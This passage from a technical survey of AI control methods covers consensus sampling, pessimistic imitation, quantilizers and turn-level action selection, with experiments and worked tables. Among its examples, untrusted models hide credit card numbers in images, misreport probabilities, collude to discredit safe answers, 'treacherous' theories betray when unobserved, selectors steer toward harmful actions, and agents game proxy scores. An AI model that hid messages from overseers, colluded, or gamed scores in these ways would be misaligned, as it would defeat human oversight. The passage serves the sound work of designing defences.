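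The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images, with 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources generated ordinary images. The third used a published method to hide an invented 20-digit credit card number in each of its images, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150. The table gives results over the 30 prompts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

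| Method | Abstained | Returned a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the three sources | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus, R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus, R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

The 33% figure follows from the setup, because one source in three always hides a number. The intervals are wide, and zero cases in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 12%.

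The adversary was also deliberately simple. For each prompt, sample and key, it gave its own image a probability of 1 and all others zero, so the ordinary sources' probabilities exposed it immediately. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, which is the easiest case for avoiding abstention. Here the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the observed rates are consistent with these. The experiment shows that the algorithm works as designed on real images, but not how it would perform with safe models that differ from each other.

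### Long texts and shared flaws

Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long texts. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work on copyright protection that found this even among models trained by the same method. If overlap shrank by 5% with every word, two models would overlap by about 0.00004 on a 200-word text, and the algorithm would abstain almost every time unless R was in the tens of thousands. The decline may be slower in practice, because a model that sees an unfamiliar punctuation style in the first half of a text tends to continue it in the second. Models should overlap much more on short, constrained answers, such as a yes or no, a chemical formula or the name of a supplier.

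One way to increase overlap is to steer all the models towards a common distribution. Kalai and colleagues suggest building this distribution from a small model too weak to hide messages, by conditioning its output on being a good response, such as a valid proof of a theorem. This is the conditional draw, with the small model as D and a validity check as the overseer. A cruder option is to multiply every chance of acceptance by 2ᴸ, capped at one. This makes abstention much rarer, but it also raises the limit on harm by a factor of 2ᴸ and gives the untrusted models L more bits.

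The algorithm also depends on having the true probabilities. Suppose model C still proposes Dogwood 90% of the time but reports a probability of 3%. The algorithm would then return Dogwood in 27% of rounds instead of 3%. An operator who runs the models can normally calculate the probabilities directly, so C cannot misreport them. But this becomes impractical, as measuring entropy does, if a model reasons at length before answering.

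Flaws that several models share are a more basic problem. If B had the same probabilities as C, the two smallest probabilities for Dogwood would be 2% and 90%, and Dogwood would make up 82% of the orders returned. The guarantee would still hold, but the two "safest" models would have an average risk of 46%.

Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers. A backdoor might still spread to several models if their developers train on the same poisoned web pages. Models from unrelated developers are less likely to share flaws, but their outputs probably also overlap less.

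The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so both harm and hidden bits accumulate over a long task. Kalai and colleagues leave open the extension to agents that take many actions.

### Removing the abstentions

In December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposed Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but records the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s candidates that had the highest chance of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assigned to it, then returns the candidate with the largest total. Ignoring the lowest probabilities is meant to stop unsafe models from blocking a good answer by assigning it a probability near zero.

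This fallback adds a term to the limit on harm, (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ, where ρ is the chance that the fallback returns something harmful. The paper treats the term as negligible for large R. That is reasonable if the models overlap well, but with Z = 0.001 and R = 100, the system uses the fallback 90% of the time.

In the supplier example with R = 1, the new method returns the only candidate whether or not it passed, which is the same as picking a model at random. Dogwood's chance goes back up to 32%. With R = 2 it is 24%, compared with 4.4% for ordinary consensus sampling. The fallback favours Dogwood because C assigns it a probability of 90%, the highest in the table.

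The paper built safe distributions from the outputs of three Qwen models and altered them to simulate unsafe ones. The next table shows where the results came from, averaged over many settings. The last column is 100% minus the other two. In the collusion tests, the unsafe models worked together to discredit safe answers.

| Setting | Method | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
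|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable consensus | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Collusion | Consensus | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Collusion | Reliable consensus | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The paper reports a fivefold increase in safety, but its measure counts an abstention as a failure. Unsafe models supplied about twice as many answers under the new method, though a smaller share of the answers given. When they were a minority, their share was 17%, compared with 28% under the old method. The new method is therefore better for users who need an answer every time, but abstaining is usually better for an agent that could do serious damage with one action.

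### The pessimistic imitator

The second construction starts with one trusted person and uncertainty about how that person behaves. An ordinary imitator averages over the ways the person might behave, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and an optimiser can exploit this. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) replaced the average with a minimum.

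The imitator begins with a large collection of theories about the demonstrator and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. A smaller α keeps more theories. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept theories gives it. If the theories give different probabilities, these lowest values add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

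Suppose an office receives its first invoice in a foreign currency. Three theories about how a careful employee behaves remain, with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. The third predicts that the employee's behaviour will suddenly change at this point.

| Action | Theory 1 (60%) | Theory 2 (39%) | Theory 3 (1%) | Ordinary imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | 70% | 60% | 10% | 65.5% | 10% |
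| Hold it for review | 30% | 40% | 10% | 33.7% | 10% |
| Wire money to a stranger | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ask the employee | | | | | 80% |

The ordinary imitator wires the money about once in 125 such cases. The pessimistic imitator never does so on its own, but it asks for help 80% of the time because of a theory with a probability of only 1%.

### Why this restores the KL guarantee

Lowering the base probabilities can only increase an agent's KL divergence from the base distribution, because the formula divides the agent's probabilities by them. If the true theory is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the employee does. An agent therefore diverges at least as much from the imitator as from the employee, so one within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the employee. If the employee would never take some action,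 the imitator also gives it zero probability, so no finite KL budget allows it.

Cohen and colleagues proved this in the same 2024 paper that showed how ordinary imitators fail. They describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

Pessimistic imitation can also lower the limit on a quantilizer's rate of harm. If the pessimistic imitator has at least a tenth of its probability left after taking the minimum, a 0.1-quantilizer can go down the ranked actions until it has collected that tenth, then multiply each action's probability by ten. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it is under the real employee, so errors in the imitation no longer add to the limit. In the earlier example of the careful employees, this would lower the quantilizer's limit from one harm in about 990 actions to one in 100,000.

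All of this requires the true theory to stay in the kept set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the probability the imitator initially assigned to it. If w is one in a million, an α of one in 100 million makes the probability of staying at least 99%. But nobody knows w for a real person, and the collection of theories might not contain a perfectly accurate one.

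The guarantee is also weaker for a whole run than for one action. In any one situation, the imitator's own choices and the answers it asks for can together make an action at most twice as likely as under the employee, but these factors can multiply over many steps. The theorem for complete runs still limits the probability of any event that the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause, but the limit shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the event's rarity.

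### How often it has to ask

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of asking tends towards zero, in the sense that the cubes of these chances have a finite sum over all time. The limit on the sum is

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³,

which can be enormous. Their toy example has a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There are about half a million theories of her taste, 17 possible actions, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If all the theories start out equally likely, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulated runs, the imitator actually asked about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever left. Whether a realistic imitator would come closer to the simulation or to the formula is unclear.

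Christiano questioned this when michaelcohen (2021) presented the result to other researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He objected that there could be many treacherous theories, each of which predicts the demonstrator perfectly until it has a chance to do damage. If they betray one at a time, the imitator has to ask a question for each betrayal. Cohen replied that most wrong theories make mistakes early, so one observation would typically eliminate a large share of them, and that treacherous ones would tend to betray at the same important moments. Christiano answered that a competent treacherous theory would avoid any moment when the imitator was likely to notice the disagreement and ask.

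They also disagreed about how probable treacherous theories are to begin with. Cohen argued that a treacherous theory has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate, so the honest part alone should be simpler. Christiano objected that the shortest program that predicts a person may not contain a simple honest part, and might instead work by finding and running another program. He thought treacherous theories might well have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the correct one, since a difference of 100 bits wouldn't be surprising in a model of a trillion bits.

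Kosoy sketched a rule that avoids much of the problem in a simplified case with two actions and a demonstrator who never acts at random. The imitator acts only if the theories favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than the maximum total weight the treacherous theories could have. Christiano agreed that this settled how many questions the imitator would ask in that case, but the rule still requires a limit on how far the treacherous theories outweigh the correct one. He added that efficient methods probably run one theory at a time, so running many could multiply the computation needed for every decision.

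### Attempts at a practical version

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a reasonable amount of computing as an open question. The theory uses every program that could describe the demonstrator, while ordinary training produces a single network. An obvious substitute is to train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives each action, but that minimum is still above zero if they all give some probability to an action the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to recommend this method where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

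*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini et al., 2026) uses a minimum of this kind to protect a model from bad training data. The method fine-tunes a separate teacher model on each supplier's dataset. As the teachers generate text, it gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and a fresh student model learns from the result. An ordinary KL penalty towards all the teachers would only average them. If one teacher made a token 50% more likely and another left it unchanged, a simple average would keep half the increase.

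In tests, the students kept skills that the datasets had in common, such as classifying what a user wants, and gave less of the unsafe medical advice introduced by the training data. But the method rescales the minimum probabilities to add up to one, whereas the pessimistic imitator would ask for help. If every teacher gives a harmful token 1% and the minimums add up to only 5%, rescaling raises that token to 20%. Rescaling lets the method avoid abstaining, but it removes the property that the KL theorem needs.

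The overseer can apply the same pessimism instead. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes rejecting an action if any plausible theory of the world gives it too high a chance of causing harm. The paper compares this to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority could outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate of the risk is always at least as high as the correct one. This approach also requires the true theory to be among the candidates, and a practical way to find the plausible theory that predicts the highest chance of harm.

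Some dependence on outside help seems unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, a learning algorithm either keeps asking its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual technical sense, however, the algorithm can avoid catastrophe while its rate of asking falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to environments where actions have lasting consequences, for an agent that can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

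## What random selection costs in performance

Random selection can reduce performance in three ways. The system may take worse actions than an agent that chose freely, it uses computation on candidates it discards, and it gives the overseer more actions to review. The extra computation and review follow directly from p and q. How much worse the actions are depends on the task, the base distribution, and how good the agent's choices would have been.

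### Draws and reviews

The conditional draw takes an average of 1/p draws and reviews per action, where p is the approval rate. An agent that knows what the overseer will accept needs only about one of each. If a task takes 70 actions and the approval rate is 0.2, the overseer reviews about 350 actions instead of 70, which takes almost three hours at 30 seconds each. Few organisations would pay a person to do this, so a program or another model would probably have to do most of the reviewing, and it might judge less well.

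A quantilizer also needs about 1/q draws per action. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that this achieves very little, since the number of draws grows as 1/q while the selection grows only as log₂(1/q). Ten bits of selection take about a thousand draws per action, and twenty bits take about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of the computation. One reply is to train a student model on the filtered draws, which moves most of the computation to a single training run. But the student only approximates the filtered distribution, so the 1/q cap no longer strictly holds.

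With both filters, the system needs 1/(pq) draws on average, or 50 if p is 0.2 and q is 0.1. The overseer can review fewer than that if the designer already knows which score marks the top tenth of approved actions. A program can then discard every draw below that score and send the overseer only the rest. The first action to pass both filters comes from the same distribution as if the overseer had reviewed every draw. If the overseer still accepts a fifth of the high-scoring actions, this takes five reviews on average. It takes more if high scores often belong to actions the overseer rejects, like the unchecked delivery promise.

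### Adding a chooser to current agents

Most agents built on language models already select actions at random, because the model samples one action from its own distribution and a program executes it. An experiment that adds a step that chooses among sampled actions can therefore also estimate how much performance an agent loses without that step. Picking uniformly at random from two independent samples gives the same distribution of actions as taking a single sample. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on robot control, relies on this equivalence for its control condition.

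Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, ran best-of-n at every turn of an agent's work. Their agents attempted the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. At each turn, a generator model wrote N candidate actions, a stronger selector model picked the one it judged most likely to make progress, and only that action ran. The next table pools the pass rates for two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, over four attempts per task.

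| Generator | Candidates per turn | Attempts passed | Average turns | Output tokens, relative to no chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1 |
| | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6 to 3.9 |
| | 8 | 76.7% | 34 to 37 | 5.6 to 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| | 4 | 52.8% | 40 to 41 | 5.2 to 5.7 |
| | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2 to 8.7 |

Judging by the gains from adding a chooser, removing it lowers K2-Horizon's score by 3 to 5 percentage points and Qwen3.6's by 5 to 8. Without it, the agent also takes 1.6 to 2.1 times as many turns but uses far fewer tokens. With two candidates per turn, the results were very close to those with no chooser. Chance variation between attempts gives these score differences a standard error of up to about three points, so the K2-Horizon result is weak evidence by itself. But *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026)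 reports gains of similar size. Going from one candidate per step to nine raised the pass rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, another agent benchmark, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench.

The number of turns affects safety as well as speed. In the earlier example, one approved draw in 2,000 caused an undetected harm. At that rate, the expected number of harms is 0.035 for a 70-turn attempt with random selection. It is half that, 0.017, for a selector that finishes in 34 turns and neither favors nor avoids harmful actions. A selector that favored harmful actions could make them up to eight times as likely at each turn, which would raise the expected number to 0.136 per 34-turn attempt, about four times as many as with random selection.

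This comparison is slightly too favorable to the selector. Bhandari and colleagues found that the selectors tended to choose longer actions that chain several commands. Each turn therefore did more, and an overseer would probably find such actions harder to review.

### What an approval filter might recover

The agents in this experiment had no overseer, so the baseline is a plain draw from D rather than a conditional draw. Some of the selector's benefit came from avoiding actions that an overseer could have rejected, and the ways attempts failed give some idea of how much.

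| | K2-Horizon, 1 | 4 | 8 | Qwen3.6, 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a wrong solution | 20.2% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 44.9% | 38.5% | 34.6% |
| Ran out of context | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Reached the time limit | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Agent error | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

("Context" is the text a model can take into account at once. The time limit was eight hours in every setting, and generating and comparing candidates used some of it.)

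K2-Horizon did better with a chooser mainly because fewer attempts stalled. It submitted wrong solutions about as often as it did without one. Stalling often involves actions that are easy to recognise. Bhandari and colleagues used a model to judge complete attempts on 36 harder tasks. By its judgments, K2-Horizon repeated a failed command in 24% of attempts without a chooser and in 8% to 10% with one. A simple program could reject any command that is empty, malformed, or an exact repeat of one that has just failed. For K2-Horizon, a conditional draw with such a filter might recover most of the lost performance without ranking anything, though nobody has shown this.

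With a selector, Qwen3.6 improved mainly by submitting fewer wrong solutions, and the habits behind those are harder to filter out. The judge found that without a selector, Qwen3.6 wrote tests that could not fail in 58% of attempts and retried without diagnosing the error in 44%. With a selector, these rates fell to 41–44% and 22%. An overseer who only checks whether each command looks safe would approve a useless test, so random selection among approved actions probably lowers the weaker generator's score by several points.

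An overseer also cannot reproduce every useful preference by rejecting actions. Compared with chance, the selectors more often picked actions that edit files and less often picked actions that only read them. Reading a file is usually harmless, so an overseer has no reason to reject it, even if the agent has already read that file many times.

Bhandari and colleagues measured these preferences by comparing the selector's picks with uniform random picks from the same candidates. An auditor could use the same comparison to look for steering. It separates the selector's influence from the generator's tendencies, but it can reveal only biases in kinds of behaviour the auditor has thought to count.

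### Whose choice is lost

The selectors were stronger than the generators, so some of the benefit came from the selectors' greater knowledge. An agent choosing among its own candidates might have gained less. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) studied this case independently at about the same time. It used TMAX-9B, a nine-billion-parameter agent, and tested several ways of choosing among eight of the agent's candidates at each step.

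| Chooser | Attempts passed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B, picking from the full list | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing candidates in pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, picking from the full list | 68.0% |

Without extra training, the small model gains only one to five points from choosing among its own candidates, so removing that choice lowers its score only slightly. Removing it lowers the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, by 18 points. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, and comparing them used about 126,000 output tokens per attempt, while picking from a list used 600.

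These results describe a draw from the agent's own distribution, which only helps if people trust that distribution. If they don't, they have to draw from a different model, and the loss can be much larger. Suppose an office trusts Qwen3.6 but not Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 scores about 88% on Terminal-Bench in public tests that used different agent software, so replacing it with draws from Qwen3.6 would lower the score by roughly 40 points. Letting a strong selector choose among eight of Qwen3.6's candidates recovers fewer than eight of those points, and gives the selector up to three bits of influence per turn, or about 100 bits per attempt. Most of the loss in this example comes from the trusted model being weaker, rather than from the random draw.

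Choosing among finished attempts gives the chooser far fewer bits than choosing at every step. One choice among three attempts is 1.6 bits for the whole task, while choosing among eight candidates at each of up to 64 steps allows as many as 192 bits. When TMAX-9B picked the best of three complete attempts, its pass rate was 55.1%, almost the same as when it compared pairs at every step. With seven attempts (2.8 bits), the pass rate was 59.2%.

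This may be because a finished attempt is easier to judge than a single command. The benefit also depends on the judge, since a smaller version of the model did worse with three attempts (34.7%) than with one (38.8%). The method needs a separate copy of the environment for each attempt, which works for fixing a program but not for sending an email. It also uses more computation for the same benefit, since Kang and colleagues matched the result of five complete attempts by choosing actions with the trained judge, with about a third of the estimated token use. A designer may therefore need extra computation to keep steering low.

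Another way to reduce both is to choose only at some steps. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) first scores a single action and generates alternatives only if the score suggests they are worthwhile. Choosing among eight candidates at ten of 40 turns gives the selector 30 bits of choice, compared with 120 if it chooses at every turn. Letting the selector also pick the ten turns can add about 30 bits, so a separate program should pick them.

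### Carey's experiments

The selectors in the experiments with language models mostly improved the true result. In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks whose proxy scores an optimiser could game.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy score | True performance | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
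| Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Duration plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball |

People supplied the demonstrations by playing. Carey trained quantilizers on the best-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey then compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy score.

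The quantilizers had better true performance than the optimiser in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, they were clearly better only in Hopper at q = 0.01. They were somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, so ranking the demonstrations brought no benefit in those two tasks. Imitation is the harder comparison to pass because it is simpler and needs no score.

Too little data may be part of the reason. The top 1% of demonstrations is 38 examples for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. A quantilizer trained this way discards most of its data, and a network trained on a handful of games may play badly even if the games were good. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't clearly increase even the proxy score.

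Video Pinball was also the only task that met the conditions for Carey's guarantee. Quantilizers did best in Hopper, where they had no guarantee. They can do well without one because the guarantee concerns the worst hidden penalty that the demonstrations allow, and an actual penalty may be much milder.

### When less selection gives better results

The example with exploits showed that stronger selection with a flawed score can make the true result worse. The small model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* can be used to calculate exactly when this happens. The next table gives its five outputs and two proxy scores.

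| Output | Base probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The table below shows increasingly strong selection using score A, which overrates the rare outputs d and e. Each row pairs a quantilizer with the best-of-n rule that can raise an output's probability by at most the same factor, so q = 0.2 is paired with n = 5.

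| Cap (n, or 1/q) | Quantilizer's average score | Quantilizer's true value | Best-of-n's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.83 | **0.79** | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.73 | **0.68** |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The best quantilizer draws from the top 20%, which consists of outputs c, d and e. It does better than any best-of-n rule because its sharp cutoff excludes a and b while leaving most of the probability on c. Its performance also falls faster than best-of-n's when the fraction is made smaller than 20%. At a cap of 100, both rules do worse than a plain draw from D, though the average score is still rising.

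There is a simple condition for when a smaller q helps. Let V(q) be the average true value of the top slice, and v(q) the true value of the actions at its lower edge, which are the next to go if q shrinks. The total value in the slice is q × V(q), and it grows at the rate v(q) as the slice widens. Differentiating gives

dV/dq = (v(q) − V(q)) / q.

Narrowing the slice therefore raises its average only if the actions at the edge are worse than that average. At q = 0.5, the edge is output b, worth 0.50, and the slice averages 0.62, so dropping b raises the average. At q = 0.2, the edge is output c, worth 0.90, and the slice averages 0.79, so dropping any of c lowers it.

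With score B, every quantilizer with q of 0.5 or less always returns the worthless output a. A quantilizer with q = 0.9 does slightly worse than D, at 0.29. Best-of-2 lowers the true value to 0.18, and best-of-8 lowers it to almost zero. With a score like this, choosing at random doesn't reduce performance and avoids a large loss.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns as selection grows stronger. The true value may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. They state a theorem that the true value under best-of-n always follows one of these patterns, with at most one turning point. However, the theorem needs a further assumption about how true value varies with the score. For example, suppose the bottom half of outputs by score are worth 0, the next 49% are worth 1, the next 0.999% are worth 0 and the top 0.001% are worth 1. The average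 true value is 0.49 with one candidate, 0.90 with ten, 0.01 with a thousand and nearly 1 with a million, so it turns twice. The theorem holds for best-of-n if the true value rises and then falls as the score increases, which is the usual picture of a proxy that fails at the extreme. Without that assumption, results at a few settings are little guide to results at untested ones.

Softening the selection can help even when the proxy misranks only a small share of responses. In one experiment, the proxy agreed with the true score on 60,000 responses, except that it reversed the order of the top 5%. With around 50 or more candidates, softening the selection by a well-chosen amount gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

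A designer can also correct the score without changing the selection rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of responses about which the scoring model is uncertain, so an unfamiliar response needs stronger evidence in its favour. This could help with score A, whose errors are on rare outputs, but probably not with score B, whose worst error is on the most common output.

### Setting q

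A designer can choose q from the rate of undetected harm they will tolerate. If that rate is H and the rate under the conditional draw is h, q must be at least h/H. With h at 0.0005 and H at 0.002, q must be at least 0.25, which allows two bits of selection per action. If the designer will tolerate only one harm in 100 tasks of 70 actions each, no q is large enough, because even the conditional draw is expected to produce 0.035 harms per task, more than the 0.01 allowed.

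The quality of the score also limits how strong selection should be. Khalaf and colleagues describe an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the point where stronger selection stops helping. It needs proxy scores and true ratings for a sample of responses, but not access to the model's probabilities. The ratings could come from people or from a better scoring model that is too expensive for everyday use. For a quantilizer, the raters can concentrate on actions inside the slice and near its edge, because the rest of D doesn't affect the comparison. Collecting 30 actions from the top 1% takes about 3,000 draws but only 30 ratings.

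This kind of calibration covers only faults that the raters can see. They will give a good rating to an action with an undetected harm for the same reason the overseer accepts it. The designer therefore needs both limits and should use the larger q. If the ratings show that the ranking doesn't improve results, as in two of Carey's tasks, the right setting is q = 1.

Once the system is running, someone will probably suggest lowering q a little. Each reduction raises the average score and looks safe because the last one caused no visible trouble. In the table for score A, the quantilizer's average score rises from 0.83 to 1.00 while its true value falls from 0.79 to 0.10. Demski and Garrabrant warned about this sudden failure. A team could protect itself by fixing q in advance and requiring new ratings of true value, not just higher scores, before changing it.

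### Tasks the base distribution rarely completes

Limiting how far a system can depart from D also limits what it can achieve. When MIRI announced quantilizers, it noted that an agent that avoids extraordinary strategies gives up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with the risks. If a complete plan drawn from D succeeds with probability s, a quantilizer over complete plans succeeds with probability at most s/q. If plans drawn from D solve a research problem once in a billion attempts, even a quantilizer with q = 0.001 has at most a one-in-a-million chance of solving it.

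The limit is less severe if somebody can judge the work step by step. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and D gets each one right a tenth of the time. Drawing the whole solution at once succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. An overseer who can recognise a correct step would need on average ten reviews per step, or 200 in total, and the conditional draw would then succeed every time. All of the selection, about 66 bits, would come from the overseer, and the agent's own goal would have no influence on the result.

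This requires a very reliable overseer. If the overseer also accepts 5% of wrong steps, the chance of a fully correct solution drops to about 0.06%. To raise that chance above 80%, the overseer can accept only around one in a thousand wrong steps. The limit on harm also no longer helps, because a factor of ten at each of 20 steps multiplies to 10²⁰. Safety then depends entirely on the overseer noticing harmful steps. For work that nobody can check until it is finished, the original limit remains.

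A little evidence suggests that step-by-step selection can extend what an agent achieves. On FeatureBench-Mini, a set of 23 programming tasks, TMAX-9B succeeded in one of 69 attempts (1.4%) on its own, four (5.8%) when it compared its own candidates in pairs, and five (7.2%) with the trained judge. These are fourfold and fivefold improvements, but the counts are small. Bhandari and colleagues concluded from their results that the base model's capabilities limit the improvement.

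A larger model usually raises the limit on performance more for each unit of added computation. K2-Horizon uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, and Qwen3.6 uses three billion. Counting only output tokens, an attempt by K2-Horizon takes about 11 times as much computation as one by Qwen3.6, and its pass rate is 26 points higher. Giving Qwen3.6 eight candidates per turn takes about six times its usual computation, plus 100,000 or more tokens from a stronger selector, and raises its pass rate by eight points. A developer who cares only about performance will therefore prefer the larger model. Random selection is worth using when people have good reason to trust the smaller model more and it can already do most of the job.
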